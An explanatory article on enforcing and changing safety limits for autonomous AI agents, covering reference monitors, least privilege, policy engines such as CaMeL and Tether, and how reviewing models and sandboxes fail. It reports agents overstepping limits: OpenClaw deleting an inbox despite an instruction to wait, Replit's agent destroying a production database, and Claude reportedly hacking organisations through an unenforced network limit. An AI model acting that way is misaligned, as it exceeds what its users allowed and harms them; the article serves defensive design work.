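# Safety limits for autonomous AI agents: how to enforce them and how to change them

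## What is an enforced limit on an AI agent?

An enforced limit is a limit on an AI agent's actions that something outside the agent applies, whatever the agent decides. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes answers, an agent can run commands, send messages, spend money and delete data, so people who use agents set limits on what they may do. A limit that is only given to the agent in words is not enforced, because it relies on the agent to comply.

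Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, lost a good part of her email in February 2026 because of this difference. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email and other accounts. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox although she had told it to pause and ask for confirmation first. The agent's message to Yue, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, refers instead to hundreds of emails.

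Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and its contents filled the agent's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. To make room, OpenClaw compressed the earlier part of the conversation, a step called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to saving a photograph as a JPEG, which discards detail. According to Yue, compaction dropped her instruction. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot that shows the agent running one deletion command after another while she typed messages asking it to stop. She ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand.

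The agent gave a different explanation. When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, it said that it did and that it had broken the rule. This is weak evidence, because her question had repeated the rule, so the agent could have agreed without remembering it. On either account, the rule existed only as text in a conversation, and no part of the software checked the deletion commands against it. Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa* adds that OpenClaw, unlike other agents, does not require a person's approval for its actions.

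Afterwards the agent wrote her rule into a notes file, MEMORY.md, and called it a "hard rule". Tom's Hardware counts this file as a safeguard because its contents survive compaction. That makes it a better place to keep an instruction, but an agent can read the instruction and still act against it. Yue may have had one real control available. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw's code reacts to a message containing only the word "stop". Her messages were worded differently and apparently went to the model like any other text.

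### How an agent acts

A language model only generates text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, has to act on that text for it to have any effect on an inbox or a database. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop.

The harness sends the model the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, such as run a command or send an email. The harness carries out the tool call or refuses it. It then adds the outcome (the command's output, an error message or a notice of refusal) to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. This repeats until the task ends.

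A short request can set off many rounds of this. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a user asks for a bug fix, and the agent reads several files, runs the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, corrects a small error and tests once more. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that the text the model has to read grows with the conversation.

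A safety limit written as an instruction sits in the same record as everything else, so it competes with a growing amount of other text and may drop out of the record, as Yue's did. A tool call has no effect until the harness acts on it, so a check at that point works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

### Instructions, permissions and limits

Yue's inbox illustrates the main terms. An *instruction* is a rule told to the agent in words, and it holds only if the agent follows it. A *permission* lets the agent take a kind of action, either freely or after approval. For example, the agent might be allowed to read mail freely but archive it only after Yue agrees. An *enforced limit* is a restriction that something other than the agent applies, whatever the agent decides. Yue's rule would have been an enforced limit if OpenClaw's harness had blocked every deletion until she pressed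 a button, and she could still have lifted it for a particular batch of mail. A *hard limit* is an enforced limit that no approval during the task can lift. If she had connected the agent to her mail through a read-only account, it could not have deleted anything, even with her approval. The *policy* is the full set of permissions and limits in force for an agent.

A permission means little unless its limits are enforced. Yue thought the agent could delete only after approval, but her software carried out deletions with or without approval.

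Research systems differ widely in how they enforce limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for their agents. One category in its classification is for designs with no known enforcement mechanism, which rely on the agent's best efforts to comply. Twelve of the 21 systems have what the paper calls deterministic enforcement, meaning that either fixed code or a person checks the action. Other designs use a second language model to judge the action. This check is also outside the agent, but it may allow an action on one occasion and block it on another.

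Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that even thorough training cannot make an instruction as good as an enforced limit. They point out that training a model "to never do X" gives a statistical guarantee, meaning that the model follows the rule with a probability that depends on the inputs and the surrounding context.

This matters over a long task because small failure rates compound. Suppose an agent follows an instruction 99% of the times it applies, and each time is independent. The chance that it follows the instruction all of the first 100 times is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, made a similar point about accuracy in general, telling Goldman that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps are independent,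 it would complete all 20 correctly about 36% of the time. Better models raise the figure for each step. But failures in practice are unlikely to be independent. They tend to come together when conditions change, and Yue could infer little about a large inbox from weeks of success on a small one.

### The reference monitor

Computer security had to deal with untrusted programs long before language models existed. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them might write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents an expert panel's solution, which was based on a mechanism called a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do. Anderson pictured the list as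 a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells.

The mechanism has to meet three requirements, and all of them carry over to agents.

- It must always be invoked. A harness that checks calls to an email tool, but lets the agent reach the same mailbox through a general command line without a check, fails this requirement.
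- It must be tamper-proof. OpenClaw's MEMORY.md fails here, because the agent wrote the "hard rule" itself and could write over it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A few lines of code that refuse every deletion would pass. A language model would not.

Anderson's example of failure was a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Anderson argued that the operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely and several attempts to break into it had already succeeded.

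The same objection applies more strongly to letting a model enforce limits on its own tool calls. Christodorescu and colleagues note that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly. A good record doesn't prove it either. Anderson wrote that when testers tried to break into a system and failed, they could conclude only that its security was unknown.

The reference monitor controls which operations a program may perform, but a permitted operation can still be a mistake. An agent with permission to archive mail can archive the wrong mail. The monitor also needs to check actions at a level where rules make sense. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that operates a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is close to useless there, since the same click can open a page or submit a payment. Designers therefore also have to decide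 where to put the check, for example in a policy engine that tests each call against fixed rules or in a sandbox that isolates the agent from most of the machine.

### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

A reference monitor applies a list but does not determine what should be on it. The usual starting point for deciding what to include is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which collects eight design principles. Two of them apply directly to an agent's policy.

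Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to a well-meaning agent as much as to a hostile one. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it needs no other access to the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges. The designer of a phone app can list its permissions once, because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent's needs depend on requests that the user has not yet made, which makes least privilege hard to apply.

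Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser, argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permitted actions tends to make the system refuse something it should allow, and somebody soon complains. An error in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. Suppose a company connects its customer-service agent to a new tool that issues refunds, and forgets to update the policy. If the policy lists forbidden actions, the agent can issue refunds from the first day, whereas if it lists permitted actions, the agent cannot use the tool until someone adds a rule for it.

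Saltzer and Schroeder saw a violation of these principles as a warning to re-examine the design. They did not treat the principles as absolute.

### A coding agent for an online shop

An online shop might use a coding agent to maintain its website. The agent has tools to read files, edit code, run tests, push changes to its own branch (a separate copy of the code that customers never see), deploy a new version to the live site, and delete a database. The shop's first policy might look like this.

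| Tool call | What the harness does | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Carries it out | Permission, free |
| Edit code | Carries it out | Permission, free |
| Run tests | Carries it out | Permission, free |
| Push to its own branch | Carries it out | Permission, free |
| Deploy to the live site | Waits for a person to approve this deployment | Permission, after approval |
| Delete a database | Refuses, whoever approves | Hard limit |
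| Anything else | Refuses until someone adds a rule | Fail-safe default |

In Anderson's terms the table is a single row of the access matrix, turned on its side.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix an error in how the checkout rounds prices. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and pushes the result to its branch, and the harness carries out each call immediately. The agent then calls the deployment tool. The harness holds this call until a person reviews and approves the change, and then the new version goes live. Later, the agent runs into old test records and makes a call to delete the database that contains them. The harness refuses the call and notifies the model, which can then look for another way to finish or tell the developer that it cannot.

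The limits in the table are enforced only if the harness, or something else outside the agent, applies them. If the shop just pasted the table into the agent's prompt, it would have seven instructions rather than enforced limits.

### Allowing an action and changing the policy

When a person approves the deployment of the checkout fix, they are making a decision under the policy. The table doesn't change, so the next deployment will also wait for approval. If the same person tells the harness to allow every deployment from now on, they change the table and give the agent a *standing permission*, which stays in force for later actions and tasks.

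The same prompt can offer both decisions. Michael and Roesner found research systems that give users fixed options such as "Always", "Once" or "Never", as mobile phones do. Two of the systems in their survey treat a user's decision as an update to the policy and apply it to later requests. A user who only wants to finish the current task may therefore change the rules for later ones.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that to find out whether a user could ever read a certain file, one has to check whether the user has access now, whether the user can change the rule on who has access, whether the user can change the rule on who may change that rule, and so on. They made the same point about hardware. A special register in the processor set the range of memory that a program could use. If any program could load new values into the register, there would be no protection, so only the supervisor,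 a program with special status, could be allowed to do so.

The online shop could easily give the agent permission to edit its own limits by accident. Its policy lets the agent edit code freely, so if the policy file is in the same folder as the code, the agent may also edit the policy, including the hard limit on deleting the database. The shop has to keep the policy somewhere the agent cannot write to, and it needs a separate rule on who may change it.

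## Where in the system should limits be enforced?

The shop can apply its policy in five places: the model's instructions and training, a reviewing model that reads each proposed action, a policy engine that checks each tool call against fixed rules, the sandbox where the agent's commands run, and the credentials and remote services the agent depends on. Different information is available at each place, so each catches different mistakes.

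| Place | What it can see | What it cannot stop | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and training | The whole conversation, including the purpose of the task | Any call that the model makes anyway | The shop writes the instructions; the model's developer does the training |
| Reviewing model | The request and the proposed action, as text | Effects that the text doesn't reveal, and actions it misjudges | The reviewer's supplier; the shop describes what is normal |
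| Policy engine | The tool and its arguments and, in some designs, earlier calls and the origin of data | What a permitted program does once it is running | The developer who writes the rules |
| Sandbox | Files, network connections and processes | Harmful use of an open file or connection | The administrator of the machine |
| Credentials and remote services | The account and the operation it requests | A wrong action within the account's rights | The administrator of each service |

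Only the last four can enforce a limit.

### One upload through all five

Suppose the shop adds two tools, one that reads customer orders and one that uploads a file to an outside address. A developer asks the agent to find out why the checkout still rounds some prices wrongly, and to send the evidence to the support desk of the company that processes the shop's card payments. The agent reads a few hundred orders, writes the faulty ones to a file called rounding.csv and calls the upload tool. The file also lists customers' names and addresses, and the shop has a rule against sending customer data outside the company.

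The agent's instructions contain that rule. The model also has the request and the contents of the orders, so it has enough information to leave the names out, and training may make it more likely to do so. But the request gives it a reason to include them, and the instructions can't affect a call the model has already generated.

The reviewing model receives the request and the proposed call. It can judge meaning, so it might recognise that explaining a rounding error doesn't require a home address. If it receives only the call, it has little information except the file name. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source version of the reviewing model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that this version let through about 8% of harmful runs.

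The policy engine has exact information about the tool, the file name and the destination. A rule that permits uploads to the payment company would allow this upload because the destination is correct, while a rule that forbids every upload would block it along with the harmless ones. To distinguish this upload from harmless ones, the engine has to record where the contents of rounding.csv came from, which simple engines don't do.

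The sandbox controls the network connection, so if the shop has opened a connection to the support desk, the file goes through regardless of its contents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly points out that a sandbox that permits outgoing email will also let through a plausible message containing confidential data. Sandboxes are more useful for blocking access to files and destinations that nobody thought to write a rule about, provided that their settings are narrow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the loss of a production database in July 2025 to a sandbox that was too permissive and gave Replit's coding agent write access to live resources during a development task.

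Narrower credentials could have prevented the problem much earlier. If the agent's database account had shown prices and order numbers but hidden names and addresses, uploading rounding.csv would have been harmless even if every other check had failed. But the database receives only a valid login and a query, with no information about the task, so it can't prevent a mistake that the account's permissions allow. Somebody also has to set up a narrow account in every service the agent uses.

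A limit in the remote service also covers every route to that service. When Michael and Roesner tried ChatGPT, its ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission. In agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and the agent used Gmail freely. A restriction on the Gmail account itself would have applied in both modes.

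Credentials are therefore the best place to enforce a limit that never depends on context, such as the shop's ban on deleting the database. An account without permission to delete the database can't do so even if the harness has a bug. The rule about customer data is harder to place, because whether an upload breaks it depends on what the agent did earlier.

### What a monitor can enforce

The shop's exact rule is that the agent must send nothing outside the company after reading customer data. In 2000, the American computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program run and stop it before it breaks a rule. He modelled such a monitor as a *security automaton*, which has a set of states, a starting state and a table of transitions. The automaton changes state as the program acts. If the table has no transition for the next action,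 the monitor blocks it.

Two states are enough for the shop's rule.

| State | Agent reads customer data | Agent sends something outside | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Allow, move to Exposed | Allow, stay in Clean | Allow, stay in Clean |
| Exposed | Allow, stay in Exposed | No transition: block | Allow, stay in Exposed |

The automaton starts in the Clean state, where the agent may upload anything. When the agent reads the orders, the automaton moves to Exposed. No transition leads back to Clean, so the monitor blocks the call to upload rounding.csv.

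A stateless list of allowed tools can't express this rule, because it allows or denies each action regardless of what happened before. The rule permits the agent to upload a file and then read the orders, but forbids it to read the orders and then upload the file. A list that allows both actions allows them in either order, and a list that denies either one also blocks the permitted order. Conditions on the arguments don't help, because the file name and the destination can be the same in both cases.

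Schneider's result also means that monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that something bad never happens. Formally, let P be the set of acceptable runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in P. The monitor has to block the last action of that beginning.

Some sensible rules don't have this form. "Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer" is a *liveness property*. The answer could always come later, so no particular step can be blocked for breaking the rule. "What the agent sends outside would be the same whatever the customer data contained" compares several possible runs, but a monitor observes only one. Sistla and colleagues state that their engine has both limitations.

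The two-state automaton is also crude. Once the agent reads the orders, it cannot upload anything outside the system for the rest of the task, even a status report with no customer data. A finer rule needs a label for each file or value instead of one state for the whole agent.

### Rules about one call at a time

*Progent* (2025) checks every tool call without such labels, by wrapping each of the agent's tools. Its JSON-based rules allow or forbid a tool depending on the call's arguments, and they can specify what happens when Progent blocks a call. The shop could allow uploads only to the payment company, and only from a folder that it keeps free of customer data.

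Progent partly makes up for its lack of memory by rewriting its rules. A language model can draft a policy for each task from the user's request. After a tool returns a result, a model judges whether the restrictions need to change and, if so, drafts the change. In the shop's case, Progent could block the upload tool once the agent had read the orders.

Fixed code still checks each call, but the rules it applies now come from a model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could cause the update step to relax the rules by accident. Writing the rules by hand avoids this, but people also make mistakes, and the guarantee depends on the rules being correct.

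### Rules about where data came from

Researchers built CaMeL and FIDES in 2025 to defend against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. Both systems label data and check the labels when the agent calls a tool.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL divides work between two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, but can't give the planner instructions. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with its sources and with who may read it, and a policy function allows or denies each call based on those tags.

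For the shop, the plan would fetch the orders, pick out the faulty ones and upload them to the payment company. The interpreter would tag the faulty orders with the customer database as their source and the shop's staff as their allowed readers. The payment company isn't an allowed reader, so the policy would deny the upload. A status report from another source would carry a different tag and could still be uploaded.

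Wang and colleagues report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its 2025 evaluation. Its main weakness is rigidity, because the planner fixes its program before reading the data. But this also allows software to check the program before it runs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic to CaMeL so that these checks can cover the liveness properties that a run-time monitor can't enforce.

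*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which has a planner that works step by step. It faces the same difficulty as the two-state automaton, because once a confidential result enters the conversation, everything the model does afterwards counts as confidential. FIDES therefore stores the result in a variable that the model can pass to another tool without reading it. It does this only when adding the result would raise the conversation's label, so the model can still read ordinary results. If the model needs to know something about a hidden value, FIDES can inspect the variable and force the answer into a fixed format. According to Wang and colleagues, FIDES blocked every prompt-injection attack in its 2025 evaluation.

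Mandatory access control is an older approach in which a central policy governs how information moves, and ordinary users and programs can't override it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents in a system called SEAgent. Each tool gets five labels: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for every movement of information between users, agents, tools and databases. A policy describes a forbidden path through the graph.

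One of SEAgent's policies blocks an email if a path leads to it from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. This policy is equivalent to the two-state automaton, and the shop would need only to replace email with its upload tool. SEAgent is less strict than its name suggests. It allows any action that no policy matches, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. When a policy requires SEAgent to ask the user, the user can also choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a standing permission that takes priority from then on.

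Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. IsolateGPT, an earlier design they tested for comparison, reduced task success by up to 34%. The results for SEAgent are less independent than they look because its developers wrote its policies for the kinds of attack they then tested.

### Checking what a command does

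A rule about uploads is easy to apply when the agent has an upload tool. But coding agents mostly work through a command line, where a single call can run a script that reads files, changes them and contacts other computers. The text of the command may show none of this, and running the command to find out may do the damage before anyone can stop it.

Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, built Tether for this problem. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, so that changes don't reach the real files, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It also records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and infers from them a sequence of simpler actions, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards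 both.

Tether tracks a label for the agent's context (everything the model has read so far), a label for each file or network address, and the agent's current level of privilege. Labels are ranked, for example with Public below Sensitive. When the agent reads a file, the context gets the higher of its own label and the file's. When a command copies a file, the copy gets the original's label and the context's label stays the same.

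Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a report that the agent sends to an outside site three commands in a row:

1. The agent uploads the report. Its label is Public, so Tether allows the upload.
2. The agent copies a confidential inventory over the report. Tether allows the copy and changes the report's label to Sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the first command, character for character, and Tether blocks it.

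An unrelated public file can still go out afterwards, which the two-state automaton would not allow if it treated the copy as a read.

The policy language is embedded in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. This lets Tether's developers prove statements about every possible sequence of actions. For example, they can prove that secret data never enters the agent's context if it wasn't there at the start. They proved seven such statements about a policy of 24 rules.

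They tested that policy on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Fifty of the 74 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, which a cautious administrator might want to know about anyway. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files along with everything else. Because the test used recordings, it couldn't measure how many tasks agents would complete under the policy, and the wrong blocks are the nearest measure of how much it would interfere with harmless work.

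Perfect detection is less impressive than it sounds because the 344 runs include only those in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. According to Sistla and colleagues, no formal monitor can handle 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because they require an understanding of content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. The developers also refined the policy against recordings from these benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work. Real attacks are rare, and if one run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with these error rates would block that run and about 47 harmless ones.

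### Privilege that no task needed

A test that counts successful attacks can make a defence look better than it is. If the model ignores an injected instruction, it never proposes the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would have stopped it. *AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the defence directly by generating calls that an ordinary task doesn't need and checking which ones the defence would allow.

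One task asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and raise a monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. The agent needs to read the notice, list the scheduled payments and update one of them. It doesn't need to check the account balance or redirect a different payment to a stranger. Each unneeded call *c* gets a weight *w(c)* of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether anyone can undo it and whether it affects other people or money. The score, *over-privilege leakage*, is

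leakage = (sum of *w(c)* over the unneeded calls that the defence allows) ÷ (sum of *w(c)* over all unneeded calls)

Sharma and colleagues also count the legitimate calls a defence refuses and the tasks the agent still completes, because a defence that refused everything would score a perfect 0. They generated 10,471 tests from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. In these results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the defence's policies or made its decisions.

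| Defence | Leakage | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without → with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant (a model predicts the user's decision) | 0.081 | 8.8% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 41.5% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 22.7% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A (a model writes one policy per task) | 0.111 | 30.9% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode (a reviewing model) | 0.301 | 1.3–2.5%, on fewer calls | 92.4% → 89.0% |

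For comparison, a plain list of the tools each task needs scores 0.355. A list that also fixes every argument to its value in the benchmark's solutions scores 0.002 and still lets through 91% of the required calls on an average task. Nobody has those solutions in advance, but these results show that tight limits and useful work are compatible.

Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of privilege open, yet agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks under Progent. Task completion under Progent depends on the model that writes the rules, and it fell to 82.5% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The update step seems worthwhile, since leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161 when Sharma and colleagues switched it off. On the rent task, however, Progent allowed the correct payment but would also have allowed a payment of 0.01, while CaMeL refused even the correct payment.

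The ranking of the first four defences means little, because their confidence intervals overlap and AC4A's score ranged from 0.096 to 0.136 over three identical runs. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest follow from how Sharma and colleagues constructed the calls. The gap between each of the five defences and the ideal list is much larger than these uncertainties.

### Who can write the rules?

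Michael and Roesner found three aims in their survey of 21 proposals: low effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement. No proposal fully achieves all three. Twelve reduce the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the request. Of those twelve, five also enforce rules deterministically, and two others have formal rules. The survey found no system whose developers had proved that the enforcement code works, and only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

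The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 were better at letting users change permissions. Otherwise the agents tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent requests for approval or a reviewing model that users could barely inspect or control. In the Claude chatbot, the setting "Needs approval" sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user. Michael and Roesner saw the chatbot create an email draft this way, and the only other options were to always allow the tool or to block it. OpenAI's Codex has a visible switch for its reviewer, but it covers every tool in the session. The companies don't publish the internals of these products, so the findings describe only what a user could observe.

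Wang and colleagues explain the gap by who writes the rules. They examined 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, and found that the most reliable enforcement uses languages the fewest people can write. Ordinary users write plain sentences in a file such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads as instructions, and rely on the model to comply. Developers write configuration files for policy engines, and administrators control the operating system and the accounts. Users therefore get the weakest enforcement unless they learn to program. None of the 21 products let users label data by how far they trust it, although eight of the papers proposed ways to do so.

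Using a language model to translate plain sentences into formal rules would help, but the translation can leave things out. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, whose generated rules covered about 71% of what was necessary. Tether enforces its 24 formal rules deterministically, but somebody has to write and maintain them. A small shop would do better to begin with accounts with narrow permissions and a closed network, which need less specialised knowledge and still work when a rule is missing.

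### A limit that is not in force

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that evaluations it had believed were isolated had live internet access. A BBC article, which Michael and Roesner cite when describing the dangers of agents, reported that Claude had hacked three organisations as a result. The evaluators had planned to limit network access, but the systems that ran the tests did not enforce that limit.

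Such a gap is hard to notice, because a missing limit and a working one look identical until the agent tries the forbidden action. As Saltzer and Schroeder point out, nobody complains about errors that allow too much. Tether's proofs don't rule out such gaps, because they cover its simplified actions and hold in practice only if Tether correctly infers those actions from what a command does. Sistla and colleagues therefore test that inference separately. They generate sequences of file operations for which they know the right decision, carry them out in many ways, and check whether Tether decides correctly. They also have another model attack Tether. These tests exposed faults in the tracing, and the share of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

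The shop can test its own limits on a smaller scale. A script inside the sandbox tries to connect to an outside server that the shop owns but has left off the allowed list. Another uses the upload tool to try to send a file of made-up customer records. A third logs in with the agent's credentials and tries to delete a spare database. All of these attempts should fail, and the shop should repeat them whenever somebody changes the harness, the network or an account. It also needs one test that should succeed, such as uploading a harmless status report, because a broken network connection could otherwise be mistaken for a working limit.

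## Which actions should be forbidden outright, and which should need permission?

The online shop's policy allows its agent four actions without approval, requires approval for deployments and forbids deleting a database. Most developers would probably choose similar rules by instinct, but the shop will keep adding tools and needs criteria for sorting them. The four most important criteria are whether anyone can undo the action, how much damage it can do, whether it affects people who didn't agree to the risk, and whether it weakens the logs or the agent's limits.

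### Whether anyone can undo it

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to build, defend and test software, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". For example, if the agent breaks a file and the developer restores it, the error wastes only ten minutes.

Undoing an action is harder than it sounds. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were:

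- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can put that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Under the third requirement, nothing counts as undoing a disclosure. If the agent emails customers' addresses to the wrong company, the shop can delete its copy of the message, but the company still has the addresses. Restoring a backup can also erase other people's work, as it did in tests where someone else had edited a file after the agent did.

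Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4. R0 calls only read data. The user can reverse an R1 call exactly, and can compensate for an R2 call with a small, acceptable difference remaining. Destructive operations inside a closed system are usually R3. R4 covers any intended delivery of content to outsiders and, as a fail-safe default, every call that the classifier doesn't recognise. Their software asks for approval for calls in R2 and above.

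They applied the classes to 536 tools that connect to models through MCP, a common standard. They labeled about 62% of the tools R0 and 21% R4. They drafted these labels with AI assistance, and the labels are open to dispute. Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft labels and 67 were higher.

Agents seem to take irreversible actions rarely. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. A model judged each call separately, and all the calls came from one company's customers. If the figure is roughly right, requiring permission for every irreversible action would interrupt agents about once every 125 calls.

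### Damage, consent and the limits themselves

A reversible action can do a lot of damage. If the agent deploys a version of the checkout that charges everyone ten times the right price, the shop can restore the old version within minutes, but by then it will have overcharged some customers. An irreversible action can be trivial, such as sending the payment company a status report with a spelling mistake.

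An approver can consent only to risks that she is entitled to take. A developer can accept the risk of losing her own unfinished code, but not the risk of leaking the data of 5,000 customers who have never heard of the agent. When the loss would fall on outsiders, the action needs a tighter limit or an approver who is responsible for those people.

Actions that weaken logs or limits may do no direct damage, but they make later harm more likely and harder to trace. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades financial agents' actions in twelve classes. It puts changes to protections, such as the rules on who may alter a branch of code, near the top and labels them "risk-amplifying". The highest class includes creating other agents and giving them credentials. Logs also matter to the people who grant permissions. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let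 the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

Applied to the shop's six actions, the criteria give this result.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Possible damage | Affects outsiders? | Weakens logs or limits? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Nothing to undo | Small, if the folder holds no secrets | No | No | Allow |
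| Edit code | Yes, from the version history | Small until someone deploys it | No | Yes, if the policy file is in the folder | Allow, except for policy and logging files |
| Run tests | Yes, if they use test data | Small inside a sandbox | No | No | Allow in the sandbox |
| Push to its own branch | Yes | Small | No | No | Allow |
| Deploy to the live site | Partly, because orders already placed remain | Large | Customers | Possibly, if the new version logs less | Ask |
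| Delete a database | Only from a backup, without the latest orders | Very large | Customers | Yes, if it holds logs | Forbid |

The answers depend on details that a tool's name doesn't show, such as which folder the agent edits and which data the tests use. Rules therefore often have to depend on a call's arguments, and two rules may then apply to the same call. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that the system first check the rules that forbid actions, then those that allow actions without approval, and send any remaining call to a person. The shop's policy is stricter and refuses any action that no rule covers.

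### A rule for allowing, asking and forbidding

The criteria don't settle how large a risk has to be before the shop should ask about an action or forbid it. Some simple arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *V* the action's value if it is harmless, *c* the cost of asking, and *r* the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action. The expected value of each choice is

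- allow: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*
- ask: (1 − *p*)*V* − (1 − *r*)*pL* − *c*
- forbid: 0

Asking is better than allowing when *c* is less than *r·p·L*, the expected loss that the reviewer prevents. Forbidding is better than asking when (1 − *p*)*V* is less than (1 − *r*)*pL* + *c*, the expected loss that gets past the reviewer plus the cost of asking. If asking isn't worth its cost, the shop chooses between allowing and forbidding, and forbidding is better when (1 − *p*)*V* is less than *pL*.

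Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action causes a $100,000 loss, and asking permission costs $1 of somebody's time. The expected loss from allowing an action without asking is $100. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two values of *r*, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches. In one experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the company's reviewing model caught 89%.

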